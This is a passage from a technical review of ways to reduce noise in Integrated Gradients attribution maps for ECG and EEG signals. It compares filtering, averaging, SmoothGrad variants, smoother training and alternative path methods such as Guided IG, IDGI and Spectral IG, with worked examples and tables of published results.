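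Part of this improvement comes from the score, which ignores negative values. Suppose the correct photograph has attributions (3, −1, 3, −1) and another has (1, −1, 1, −1). The correct one has 6 of the 8 units of positive attribution, or 75%. Averaging within each photograph changes every value to 1 in the correct one and 0 in the other, so the correct one's share rises to 100%. But summing the original values over each photograph would already have shown their net contributions, 4 and 0.

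In a second test, Rao and colleagues cut the connections in the network so that only one of the four photographs could affect the chosen output. Unfiltered IG gave the other three no attribution, because their gradients were zero. Smoothing lowered the score slightly because it spread attribution across the borders to those three photographs, which violates the dummy property.

Smoothing improved gradient times input on the VGG networks, but not on the ResNets or on a VGG network with added batch normalisation, a layer that centres and rescales its inputs. Rao and colleagues suggest that the centring scrambles the signs of contributions and shifts the evidence into the network's constant terms. Smoothing still improved IG, probably because IG's sums account for these constants. For example, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ outputs 2 at $x = 3$. IG with a zero baseline also gives 2, while gradient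 times input gives 3.

Filtering also beat SmoothGrad applied to IG in the grid test, even though SmoothGrad used 15 noisy copies per image and the best of several noise levels. But the filter widths are hard to transfer to signals. Many of the tests used a filter 129 pixels wide on images 448 pixels wide. The same proportion of a ten-second ECG is 2.9 seconds, which would blur several heartbeats together. The tests also measured only how well the maps identified which quarter of the image mattered, and most questions about signals require finer detail.

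### The missing test on signals

No published study seems to have run a deletion test on IG maps of signals both before and after filtering. The closest is an example by Cui and colleagues, who used gradient times input instead of IG. A network had classified a three-second EEG as "drowsy", and the recording contained bursts of the alpha rhythm (about 10 cycles per second), a known sign of drowsiness. High-frequency noise made the raw map unreadable. After Cui and colleagues removed all values below a threshold and applied a five-point moving average, the bursts became clearly visible in four channels.

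Deleting the highlighted parts, 28% of the data, lowered the probability of "drowsy" from 1.0 to 0.28. This shows that the highlighted parts matter, but not that the filter helped, because there is no result for deleting 28% of the data at random or by the raw map. In the main experiment, deleting less than 10% of the data, as ranked by the raw maps, brought the average probability below 0.2. The raw ranking may therefore be better, although scattered zeros could also do more damage than continuous ones.

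The threshold also changes the map more than the filter does. It removes all negative attributions before the averaging starts, so they can't cancel positive ones, and completeness is lost at that step.

### Averaging over heartbeats

One can average the map at the same moment across many heartbeats instead of across neighbouring time points. This reduces noise without blurring the map in time, provided the beats are aligned.

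Plagwitz, Bickmann and colleagues pool finished IG maps in *The Rlign algorithm for enhanced electrocardiogram analysis through heart rate–corrected ECG alignment* (2026). They compute an absolute IG map for each recording in the test set and find the tip of every tall spike in the ECG. They keep the segment from 35 ms before the tip to 55 ms after it at its original length, and stretch or compress the rest of the beat to a standard heart rate. They then reduce each recording's map to one beat, so that the maps can be averaged over the test set.

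The average map peaked at the T wave for abnormalities of the ST segment and T wave, which follow the spike, and at the spike for older heart attacks. Both results match what cardiologists expect. They also agree with results from a simpler model, which Plagwitz and colleagues tested by shuffling one interval of the heartbeat at a time and measuring how much performance dropped.

Stretching a map by interpolation changes its total. Going from 400 samples to 500 raises the sum by about a quarter, so each value needs to be multiplied by 400/500 to preserve completeness. Taking the median over beats does not preserve the total either. For example, if three beats have attributions of 0, 0 and 6 at some point, the mean is 2 but the median is 0.

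The median also hides events that occur in only one beat, such as a premature beat. Plagwitz and colleagues recommend analysing individual beats when the rhythm or a single patient's case matters. They add that opposing patterns in different patients can weaken an average, and that the fixed stretch they use around the spike may not suit conditions that widen the spike.

Averaging over beats cannot remove an error that all the beats share. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) pooled maps from 13 methods over two beats per recording, for networks that detect four heart conditions. They stretched each beat to 500 steps, kept only positive attributions, and measured how much of that attribution fell in the part of the heartbeat that medical guidelines associate with the condition. For comparison, the table includes the gradient multiplied by the sign of each reading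 alone, which removes the influence of the signal's height.

| Condition | Relevant part of the beat | IG | Gradient times sign | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | Interval before the spike | 28.1% | 65.5% | 34.0% |
| Ischemia (poor blood supply) | ST segment, after the spike | 29.0% | 52.2% | 38.1% |
| Right bundle branch block | The spike | 96.2% | 73.1% | 31.9% |
| Left bundle branch block | The spike | 80.6% | 66.3% | 31.9% |

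IG scored very well when the relevant part of the ECG was tall and worse than chance when it was low. The size of its attributions also tracked the size of the signal more closely than any other method's, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. Gumpfer and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the parts named in the guidelines, so the low scores don't prove that IG is wrong. But the results show that a clean average over thousands of beats can still largely reflect the height of the ECG. This also weakens the findings of Plagwitz and colleagues, since the spike and the T wave are both tall. The difference between the two average maps in that study is better evidence than either map alone.

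Filtering could improve such scores for the wrong reason. When Gumpfer and colleagues widened the relevant regions by 20 steps at each edge, several methods that follow the signal's height rose above chance for all four conditions, because the wider regions included some of the spike. A filter that spreads the spike's attribution into the ST segment would have a similar effect.

### Averaging over repeated trials

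EEG experiments often repeat a stimulus many times, so the maps can be aligned at the start of each stimulus. In *Enhanced Neural Responses to Self-Name Stimuli* (Duan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 38 people heard rare sounds among frequent ones, such as their own name among other names. A network learned to distinguish the brain's responses to rare and frequent sounds. Duan and colleagues computed IG with an all-zero baseline for every rare sound that the network classified correctly, then averaged the maps over trials and people.

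They then examined the average in 50 ms windows, from 50 to 450 ms after the sound. In each window, they used a permutation test to find electrodes whose attribution differed consistently across people from the average of all electrodes, and corrected for the number of electrodes tested. For people's own names, attribution was highest between 200 and 400 ms. This fits the timing of the P300, a brain response to rare events, which peaked at 371 ms.

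If the noise in the maps is independent between trials, averaging 100 of them reduces it tenfold. But the P300 is a large deflection, so multiplying by the signal favors it whatever the network does. Maps from an untrained copy of the network, averaged in the same way, would show how much of the peak comes from this multiplication. If the brain responds 30 ms earlier in some trials and 30 ms later in others, averaging also blurs the map, as a filter would.

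### When filtering is justified

Filtering is easiest to justify when the network responds to the strength of a rhythm, because the map's gaps at the zero crossings are then unrelated to which moments matter, as with the energy detector described earlier. For a rhythm of 10 cycles per second, the map rises and falls 20 times per second. At 128 samples per second, a five-point moving average like the one in Cui and colleagues' example still leaves 27% of this ripple. A 13-point average, which covers about one full cycle of the rhythm, leaves 2%.

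Filtering is harmful when neighbouring readings really do have opposite effects, as in the map (11, −9) of the model that detects a steep slope. The loss depends on the filter's width. A 62 ms filter on an ECG can erase the contrast between two readings a few milliseconds apart, but it largely preserves the contrast between two 100 ms segments.

A simple ratio shows where this may be happening. For each window, divide the size of the net attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions:

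$$C = \frac{\left|\sum_t A_t\right|}{\sum_t |A_t|}.$$

$C$ is 1 if all the attributions in the window have the same sign, and 0 if they cancel completely. For (11, −9) it is 2/20, or 0.1. A low value marks a window where the smoothed map could mislead, though it doesn't show whether the opposite effects are useful or accidental. In those windows, one can shift neighbouring readings in opposite directions by a realistic amount and rerun the network. If the output barely changes, smoothing has hidden little of practical importance. If it changes a lot, it is better to show the unfiltered map.

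## Smoothing the gradients: noisy copies, analytic averaging and training

Filtering the finished map cannot distinguish a model that compares neighbouring readings from one that only has a rippled gradient if their maps are alike. Smoothing the gradients can distinguish them, because it uses the network's response to altered inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the recording. Other methods calculate the average more directly, or train the network to have smoother gradients.

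### SmoothGrad on top of IG

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad for the plain gradient, but it works with any attribution method. With IG, it has three steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the recording and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading.
2. Compute the IG map of each copy, always with the same baseline.
3. Average the $N$ maps.

To see what the averaging does, define a blurred model whose output is the original model's average output over noisy inputs:

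$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the gradient of the blurred model is $\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+z)]$. Myana and colleagues note that SmoothGrad estimates exactly this gradient. SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient therefore explains the blurred model, apart from random error from using a limited number of noisy copies.

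For IG, the equivalence is exact only if each copy's noise is also added to the baseline. The whole path then shifts by $z$, the difference $x_i - x'_i$ stays the same, and the average is the IG map of $f_\sigma$. In the usual version the baseline stays fixed, so the noise at point $\alpha$ on the path is only $\alpha z$, and the smoothing weakens from full strength at the input to none at the baseline.

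The difference matters for the rippled model from the section on noise, $f = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$. With a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), its IG map is (11, −9), although the ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to both the input and the baseline changes the map to (1, 1). With a fixed baseline, the same noise gives (3.95, −1.95), because it doesn't average out the ripple near the baseline.

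The linear model $11x_1 - 9x_2$ has the same IG map, but both versions of SmoothGrad leave it at (11, −9) on average.

Blurring also makes IG maps less sensitive to small changes in the input. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the map jumps from (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) to (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). With noise of 0.1 on the input and baseline, the two maps are about (0.51, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.51). More generally, if the original gradient's length is at most $M$, the blurred model's gradient changes by at most $M/\sigma$ per unit of distance between inputs, where $\sigma$ is the noise level.

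### The new total

By completeness, the IG map of each noisy copy sums to $f(x+z) - f(x')$. Averaging over the copies gives

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x+z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+z)\big] - f(x').$$

The attributions now sum to the average output over noisy inputs minus the baseline output $f(x')$. If a network gives the clean recording a probability of 0.99, its noisy copies 0.70 on average and the baseline 0.10, the map sums to 0.60 instead of 0.89. A check for enough integration steps should therefore compare the sum with the average output of the same noisy copies minus the baseline output. Adding the noise to the baseline as well would replace $f(x')$ with $f_\sigma(x')$.

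For the energy detector $\sum_t x_t^2$, the extra attribution is spread evenly across the samples. With the input (1, 0, −1, 0), a fixed zero baseline and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average map is (1.25, 0.25, 1.25, 0.25). Each value rises by $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, so the total rises from 2 to 3. The gaps at the zero crossings are as deep as before, and a filter would be much better at reducing them.

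Averaging over noisy copies preserves linearity and implementation invariance. It also preserves the dummy property, because the derivative for a reading that the model ignores is zero with or without noise. The sensitivity axiom can fail. For $f = x^2 - x$ with baseline 0 and input 0.5, the output changes by −0.25. But with zero-mean noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average output over noisy copies is zero, the same as the baseline output, so the only feature gets no attribution.

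### How much noise, and how many copies

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sets the noise for images to between 5% and 20% of the input's range and uses about 50 noisy copies, partly on the recommendation of Smilkov and colleagues. With 50 copies and 100 integration steps for each, IG would need 5,000 gradients per recording. Halving the remaining random error takes four times as many copies, or 20,000 gradients. Drawing fresh noise at every point of the path estimates the same average and usually needs fewer gradients for the same precision.

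A filter needs only one map, and it beat SmoothGrad on IG in the previous section's image tests. Rao and colleagues add that SmoothGrad's results depend on the noise level and the number of copies.

No single noise level suits all data. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) reports that Smilkov and colleagues found the best noise level to be about 70% of the data's spread for handwritten digits, but only 10% to 20% for ImageNet photographs. In the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, no level seemed to produce a sharp map.

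The customary noise levels can be very large for a signal. If an ECG lead ranges from −1 to 2 millivolts, 10% of the range is 0.3 millivolts, which is more than the usual height of the P wave. A network that averages over the whole wave may still detect it, since averaging 50 samples cuts the noise to about 0.04 millivolts. But a small notch lasting a few samples would be lost in the noise, and the map would no longer show that the network had used it.

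In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found that noise of 10% to 20% was enough to push images across the network's decision boundary and clearly lower its accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because it collects gradients from this boundary, where the output changes fastest. If so, the map describes what separates the classes near the recording more than what the network computed for the recording itself.

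Noise also switches on inactive parts of the network. If a ReLU unit's input is −0.1, its derivative is 0. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at that unit makes the input positive in 16% of the copies, so the average derivative becomes 0.16. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), on weather forecasting, calls these cases *phantom activations* and argues that they highlight regions irrelevant to the original prediction. They are less of a problem if ordinary sensor noise would switch on the same units.

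The noise level can be chosen by increasing it gradually and plotting the average output. Once this average moves away from the output for the clean recording, the attributions in the map sum to a different total. An unchanged average is necessary but not sufficient, because copies that score higher may offset copies that score lower. Recorded sensor noise can also replace Gaussian noise. The averaging argument still holds, and neighbouring samples then vary together as they do in practice.

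### Agreement between networks

In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) studied whether noisy copies make maps from separately trained networks more alike. They used 100 copies per image, with noise of 15% of the pixel range. The table shows their results for IG on ImageNet. SSIM measures the structural similarity of two images, and the overlap compares the 500 highest-ranked pixels.

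| Networks compared | SSIM, plain IG | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain IG | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained on two separate sets of 500,000 images | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| ResNet50 trained with two different recipes | 0.259 | 0.294 | 0.072 | 0.141 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.172 | 0.202 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

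The overlap roughly doubled or more but stayed low, and SSIM fell for the last pair. These comparisons change more than the random seed, so they do not directly test seed agreement. Arends and colleagues did retrain from different seeds on ECGs, and adding SmoothGrad to IG apparently did not bring a large improvement there.

Ye and Farnia also proved that the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed IG maps, which they call the fidelity error, is at most proportional to the noise level and to the square root of the number of features. This error measures how close the smoothed map is to the unsmoothed one, not how faithful it is to the network. For the rippled model, smoothing changes the map from (11, −9) to (1, 1), which is a large fidelity error, but the smoothed map better predicts the effect of any noticeable change.

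They suggest prioritizing fidelity when debugging a misclassification and stability when using the maps to learn about a phenomenon. This also makes sense for signals. An engineer who wants to know why a network raised a false alarm needs the details of that network, while a cardiologist looking for signs of a disease needs a pattern that other networks also find.

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov and colleagues try to get some of this agreement from a single network by adding noise to its weights instead of the input. They multiply each weight by a random number close to 1 and average the maps of the altered networks, choosing the noise so that accuracy above chance falls by about 5%. On digits placed over photographs, NoiseGrad lowered the plain gradient's score for instability under input noise from 0.076 to 0.022, while SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.059. Faithfulness hardly changed, at 0.341 for the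 gradient, 0.347 for SmoothGrad and 0.364 for NoiseGrad, with standard deviations of about 0.15. The averaged map describes the altered networks rather than the network that made the original prediction.

### A case from bearing faults

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Gradient-Based Continuous Wavelet Transform for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, used IG with SmoothGrad to choose which frequencies of a vibration signal to give a network. They used a wavelet transform to turn each signal into an image showing how strong each frequency is at each moment, then trained a network on these images. They computed a smoothed IG map for every test image and averaged the maps over time and over images to get one importance score per frequency.

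They kept the range between the lowest and highest frequencies whose score was at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the average. Then they made new images of that range alone and used them for the final classification. In the Paderborn dataset, which has 13 classes of damaged bearings, the original images covered 0 to 32 kHz. For AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, the range with the best accuracy ended near 17 kHz. ResNet18 reached 99.54% accuracy with $\lambda = 0.3$. On both the Paderborn and MFPT datasets, values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.35 gave higher accuracy than the full range for all three networks.

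The experiment tests whether the selected range helps classification, but not whether the maps are faithful or stable. Du and colleagues did not compare IG with and without SmoothGrad, so the benefit of the noisy copies is unknown. Averaging over time and over hundreds of test images would remove much of the noise even without them.

The improvement may not require an attribution map, because each image has 224 rows and halving the frequency range gives the network about twice the frequency resolution. A range of the same width chosen by signal power would be a useful control. Du and colleagues also computed the importance scores from the test set and compared values of $\lambda$ by test accuracy, which can make the results look better than they would on new bearings.

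### SmoothTaylor

*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* was an early attempt to connect IG with SmoothGrad. Goh and colleagues replace the path from a baseline with a cloud of $R$ noisy points $z^{(r)}$ around the input, and multiply each gradient by the distance back to the input:

$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big)\, \frac{\partial f(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}.$$

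The formula comes from Taylor's theorem, which approximates the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(z)$ by the gradient at $z$ times the step from $z$ to $x$. The formula multiplies a gradient by a difference, as IG does, and averages over noise, as SmoothGrad does. It needs no fixed baseline.

However, its attributions should add up to roughly zero, unlike IG's, because the method assumes that the output at the noisy points is close to the output at the input. For a linear model, $x_i - z_i$ is pure noise and the gradient is constant, so every attribution averages to zero. In general, the average is $-\sigma^2$ times the second derivative of the blurred model, which measures how quickly its slope changes. With 150 copies and noise of 0.5, the model $11x_1 - 9x_2$ would get leftover attributions of about 0.45 and 0.37 in size, with random signs. Goh and colleagues describe the method as loosely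 satisfying completeness, but its map does not divide the output among the inputs.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the deletion test, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked squares of 15 by 15 pixels with random values, one at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the falling score. To measure noise, they took the absolute values of the map, scaled them to between 0 and 1, and averaged the differences between neighbouring pixels. They repeated this on smaller, blurred versions of the map and combined the results as an area under a curve. A map scores well only if it is smooth at several scales. On a signal, one could do the same by shrinking the map along the time axis.

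| Method on DenseNet121 | Deletion area (lower is better) | Noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| IG, average of 20 noise baselines | 21.43 | 1.39 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 0.0001, 100 copies | 23.45 | 1.79 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 0.5, 150 copies | 21.20 | 1.19 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 2, 100 copies | 23.54 | 1.19 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise tuned for deletion | 19.55 | 1.14 |
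| SmoothTaylor, noise tuned for smoothness | 22.14 | 0.99 |

SmoothTaylor beat IG with a zero baseline on both measures. But most of its advantage on deletion disappeared when IG used noise baselines, which took 1,000 gradients per image, compared with 150 for SmoothTaylor.

A ReLU network is linear within small regions, so its gradient is constant there. This explains the result for very small noise, because if all the noisy points stay in the same region as the input, they have the same gradient and averaging changes nothing. The size of these regions differs between inputs, which is why Goh and colleagues search for a separate noise level for each image. Their search directly minimises one of the two scores, so part of the gain on that score is to be expected. Tuning for smoothness also made the deletion score worse, from 21.20 to 22.14.

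### AdaptGrad

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*, set the noise level separately for each feature because SmoothGrad often creates impossible values, such as pixels brighter than white. In an earlier version of the work, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) added noise of 20% of the range of pixel values to 50 copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and 12.62% of the resulting values fell outside the range. More copies cannot remove the error this causes, because they contain impossible values too.

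AdaptGrad therefore gives less noise to features near the edge of the range. If $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the limits and $c$ is the chosen confidence level, the noise for feature $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min\big(|x_i - x_{\min}|,\ |x_i - x_{\max}|\big)}{\sqrt{2}\ \mathrm{erfinv}\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)},$$

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function. For the recommended $c = 0.95$, the denominator is about 2.24. A reading halfway between 0 and 1 gets noise of 0.22, and a reading at either limit gets none. For evenly distributed pixel values, Zhou and colleagues calculate that 1.4% of the noisy values would fall outside the range, against 16% for SmoothGrad.

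They then combined both methods with IG. Sparseness measures how strongly the map concentrates on a few pixels, and the information level comes from the map's entropy. They treat higher values of both measures as better.

| IG with a black baseline | Sparseness: plain / SmoothGrad / AdaptGrad | Information level: plain / SmoothGrad / AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.639 / 0.637 / 0.640 | 0.582 / 0.604 / 0.612 |
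| InceptionV3 | 0.635 / 0.639 / 0.644 | 0.675 / 0.717 / 0.719 |
| ResNet50 | 0.629 / 0.625 / 0.627 | 0.536 / 0.573 / 0.567 |

AdaptGrad performs only slightly better than SmoothGrad in these results, and on ResNet50 its information level is lower. Zhou and colleagues say that AdaptGrad removes almost all the noise, but neither measure assesses faithfulness, and they acknowledge that these scores are only an indirect way to judge an explanation.

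The rule could also work badly on signals. For an ECG lead ranging from −1 to 2 millivolts, the tip of a spike at 2 millivolts would get no noise, while a quiet stretch at 0 would get about 0.45 millivolts. AdaptGrad would disturb the small P wave far more than the tip of the spike. Keeping the noisy values within the range also doesn't make a recording realistic, because independent noise still breaks the close relation between neighbouring samples.

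### Replacing the sampling with a calculation

*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* addresses the amount of computation the noisy copies require. Its method, SmoothDiff, estimates the same blurred gradient as SmoothGrad but breaks the calculation up across the network. Hill and colleagues report that it is over a hundred times faster than SmoothGrad.

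By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of the derivatives of its layers. Linear layers have constant derivatives, so noise changes only the derivatives of the non-linear parts. A ReLU unit's derivative, averaged over the noise, is the probability that the unit is active. This is 0.16 for the unit in the earlier example, which has an input of −0.1 and noise of 0.1. The software can pass 0.16 backwards through the unit instead of averaging many zeros and ones.

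Averaging each layer separately can differ from averaging the whole gradient, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. In a network, the same noise affects many units at once, so the factors can be correlated. The result on a new signal network is therefore worth comparing with SmoothGrad on a few recordings, using thousands of noisy copies.

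For IG, one smoothed gradient at each of 100 path points could replace 5,000 ordinary ones. If the noise has the same size at every point, this approximates the IG map of the blurred model. The faster calculation doesn't help with choosing $\sigma$, though, and too much blur removes real detail whether the blur is sampled or calculated.

Semantic Pullbacks, a related method from *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), also avoids noisy copies. It replaces on-or-off switches inside the network with gradual ones. Because it uses its own rule for the backward calculation, its map is not necessarily the gradient of a Gaussian-blurred model.

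### Training a smoother network

Instead of blurring a finished network, one can train a network whose gradients vary less. Bhusal and colleagues motivate this with the one-layer model $f(x) = H(\sum_j w_j x_j)$ from the section on noise. If $\tilde x$ is a slightly altered input, they bound the change in its IG map by

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x) - \mathrm{IG}(x)\| \le \Big(\max|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\max|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - x'\|\Big)\,\|\tilde x - x\| .$$

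The first term depends on the steepness of $H$ and the second on its curvature. Large weights increase both, and a distant baseline increases the second. The argument applies only to smooth functions, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at its kink. It also does not prove that a particular training method will reduce these terms in a deep network.

They combined two changes to training. *Adversarial training* searches for the small change to each training image that raises the error most, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. *Feature-map smoothing* applies a Gaussian filter to the activations after an early layer, mixes the filtered channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original activations.

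The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. The instability score relates the change in the IG map to the change in the network's output.

| Dataset | Accuracy | IG sparsity (higher is better) | IG instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3% | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
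| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8% | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6% | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training had reduced this kind of stability, and feature-map smoothing restored some of it, but ordinary training still scored best on all three datasets. The maps became more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, and they report no loss on a deletion test. In a user study, 65 participants rated maps from the adversarially trained networks with smoothing as more sufficient and trustworthy. Such ratings measure how convincing a map looks, not whether it correctly describes the network.

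Accuracy drops sharply, by almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette. The scores come from 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly, so they leave out the images that the new networks misclassify.

The new network is also a different model. If a hospital uses it, IG explains the network that makes the decisions, and all the axioms still hold. But if the hospital keeps the original network for its accuracy, a cleaner map from the new one doesn't explain the original's decisions.

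For signals, a gentler option is to train with noise as large as the sensor's own. In a linear model trained on squared error, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$ to the average error. This is the penalty on squared weights from the section on noise, so training favors equal weights on redundant samples unless the contrast between those samples improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

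## Changing the path or the weight of each step

Other remedies change how IG collects its gradients and need no noisy copies or retraining. Some replace the straight path from baseline to input, while others change how much each step counts or how its effect is divided among the features.

A new path can help only where the gradients vary, so the linear model $11x_1 - 9x_2$ keeps its map of (11, −9).

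### Guided IG, Blur IG and IDGI

Guided IG (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) moves the features with small gradients first. At each step, it moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives among the features that have not yet reached their input values.

Guided IG works well on the rippled model, $f = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$, for which IG also gives (11, −9). If it moves one reading at a time in tiny steps, it first raises $x_2$ by about 0.0016, where the ripple reaches its minimum and its slope is zero. Both derivatives are then close to 1, and the path stays near this line by alternating between the two readings. The resulting map is about (1.01, 0.99), almost the same as with noisy copies. However, the steps have to be shorter than the ripple, and they would be too long with the 200 steps that Kapishnikov and colleagues used.

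Guided IG loses linearity because its path depends on the model. The path also passes through odd inputs, in which some samples of a signal have their full value while their neighbours are still at zero. Adding *anchors*, points where the path must return to the straight line, can limit this.

Kapishnikov and colleagues scored the maps by how well they separated the pixels people had marked as the object from the rest of the image (0.5 is chance). For an Inception network on ImageNet, Guided IG scored 0.712, above IG at 0.655 but below IG with SmoothGrad at 0.773. On retina scans, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, much worse than IG at 0.833, but with 20 anchors it did slightly better than IG, at 0.863. In later deletion tests on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found Guided IG better than IG on all three of their networks, but Myana and colleagues found it worse on all six of theirs.

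Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens it. The blurred copy replaces the baseline, so the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the blurred copy.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, kept the path and changed how each step's effect is divided. They argue that any part of a step at right angles to the gradient adds noise, because it doesn't change the output. If $g_i$ is the derivative for feature $i$ at step $k$, and $\delta f_k$ is the change in output during that step, the attribution is

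$$\mathrm{IDGI}_i = \sum_k \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\, \delta f_k .$$

Both the linear and the rippled model now get (1.2, 0.8). That is roughly right for the rippled model, but for the linear one it hides that raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

IDGI's formula also omits the difference from the baseline. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 0), IG gives (1, 0) and IDGI gives (½, ½), although $x_2$ stays at its baseline value. This could be useful for the missed heartbeat from the start of this report, where IG attributes nothing to a stretch of recording at exactly zero. But the map no longer shows which changes from the baseline produced the output.

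IDGI is complete and has the dummy property, but it isn't linear. Yang and colleagues show that it satisfies the sensitivity axiom if the output moves in only one direction along the path.

### Spectral IG

Spectral IG, from May 2026, adds the coarse structure of an image before its fine detail. Kim and colleagues treat the difference between input and baseline as a matrix $\Delta$ and split it by singular value decomposition:

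$$\Delta = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each component $u_i v_i^\top$ is a simple pattern, one column of numbers times one row, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The first $k$ components, weighted by their singular values, add up to the rank-$k$ matrix closest to $\Delta$. In photographs, the strong components mostly hold large shapes, and the weak ones hold texture and noise.

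The path adds the components in order of strength, with some overlap. Component $i$ starts to grow at

$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and reaches full strength at $s_i + \omega$. With the recommended $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest component grows over the first 40% of the path. One that is half as strong grows from 30% to 70%, and the weakest grow over the last 40%. At each point, the software rebuilds the image, computes the gradient, and multiplies it by the change to the next point. With $\omega = 1$, all components grow together and the method is ordinary IG.

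Kim and colleagues tested nine combinations of three datasets and three networks, using 200 steps and a black baseline. Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. Spectral IG beat IG on all nine combinations and scored best of ten methods on seven. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scored 0.342, compared with 0.312 for Blur IG, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.159 for IG. It took 16% longer than IG. In another test, they removed the half of the pixels that Spectral IG ranked highest from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with any other method's ranking.

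Much of the advantage on ResNet18 depends on the black baseline, however:

| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy of the input | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Simply giving IG a blurred baseline closes most of the gap. Kim and colleagues read the table as evidence that Spectral IG is less sensitive to the baseline, which is also true. The path changes gradually with $\omega$, so it is harder to explain why the ImageNet score for ResNet18 drops from 0.342 at $\omega = 0.5$ to 0.230 at $\omega = 0.6$.

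### Coarse to fine on a signal

Spectral IG gives the same map as IG for a signal with a single channel, such as a single-lead ECG. The signal's matrix has one row, so it has only one component, and the path is the straight line that IG uses.

With several channels, a component is a time course that the channels share in different proportions. The strongest component need not be slow or smooth. If mains hum dominates all the electrodes of an EEG, the first component is the hum. The components may therefore not run from coarse to fine, as they do in photographs, unless one first rearranges the signal, for example by stacking aligned heartbeats as the rows of a matrix.

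Kim and colleagues did not test signals, but they ran a small study on text, where the matrix has one row per word or word fragment. With $\omega = 0.4$, Spectral IG scored below IG on three of four combinations of dataset and network, and they conclude that the method is mainly for images. They also tried ordering by frequency, which would suit signals better. On images, it did worst of the four decompositions tested, scoring 0.273 against 0.405 for singular values.

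The path can also move readings that are the same in the input and the baseline. Take two leads at two time points, with a zero baseline. Lead A reads (1, 1) and lead B reads (0, 1). The strongest component alone is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 1.17 \\ 0.45 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix},$$

so lead B's first reading rises to 0.45 and then returns to 0. If the model multiplies the first readings of the two leads, its output is 0 at both ends, and IG attributes 0 to each. Adding the components strictly one after the other gives lead A's reading 0.22 and lead B's −0.22. Completeness holds, but both attributions come entirely from the detour.

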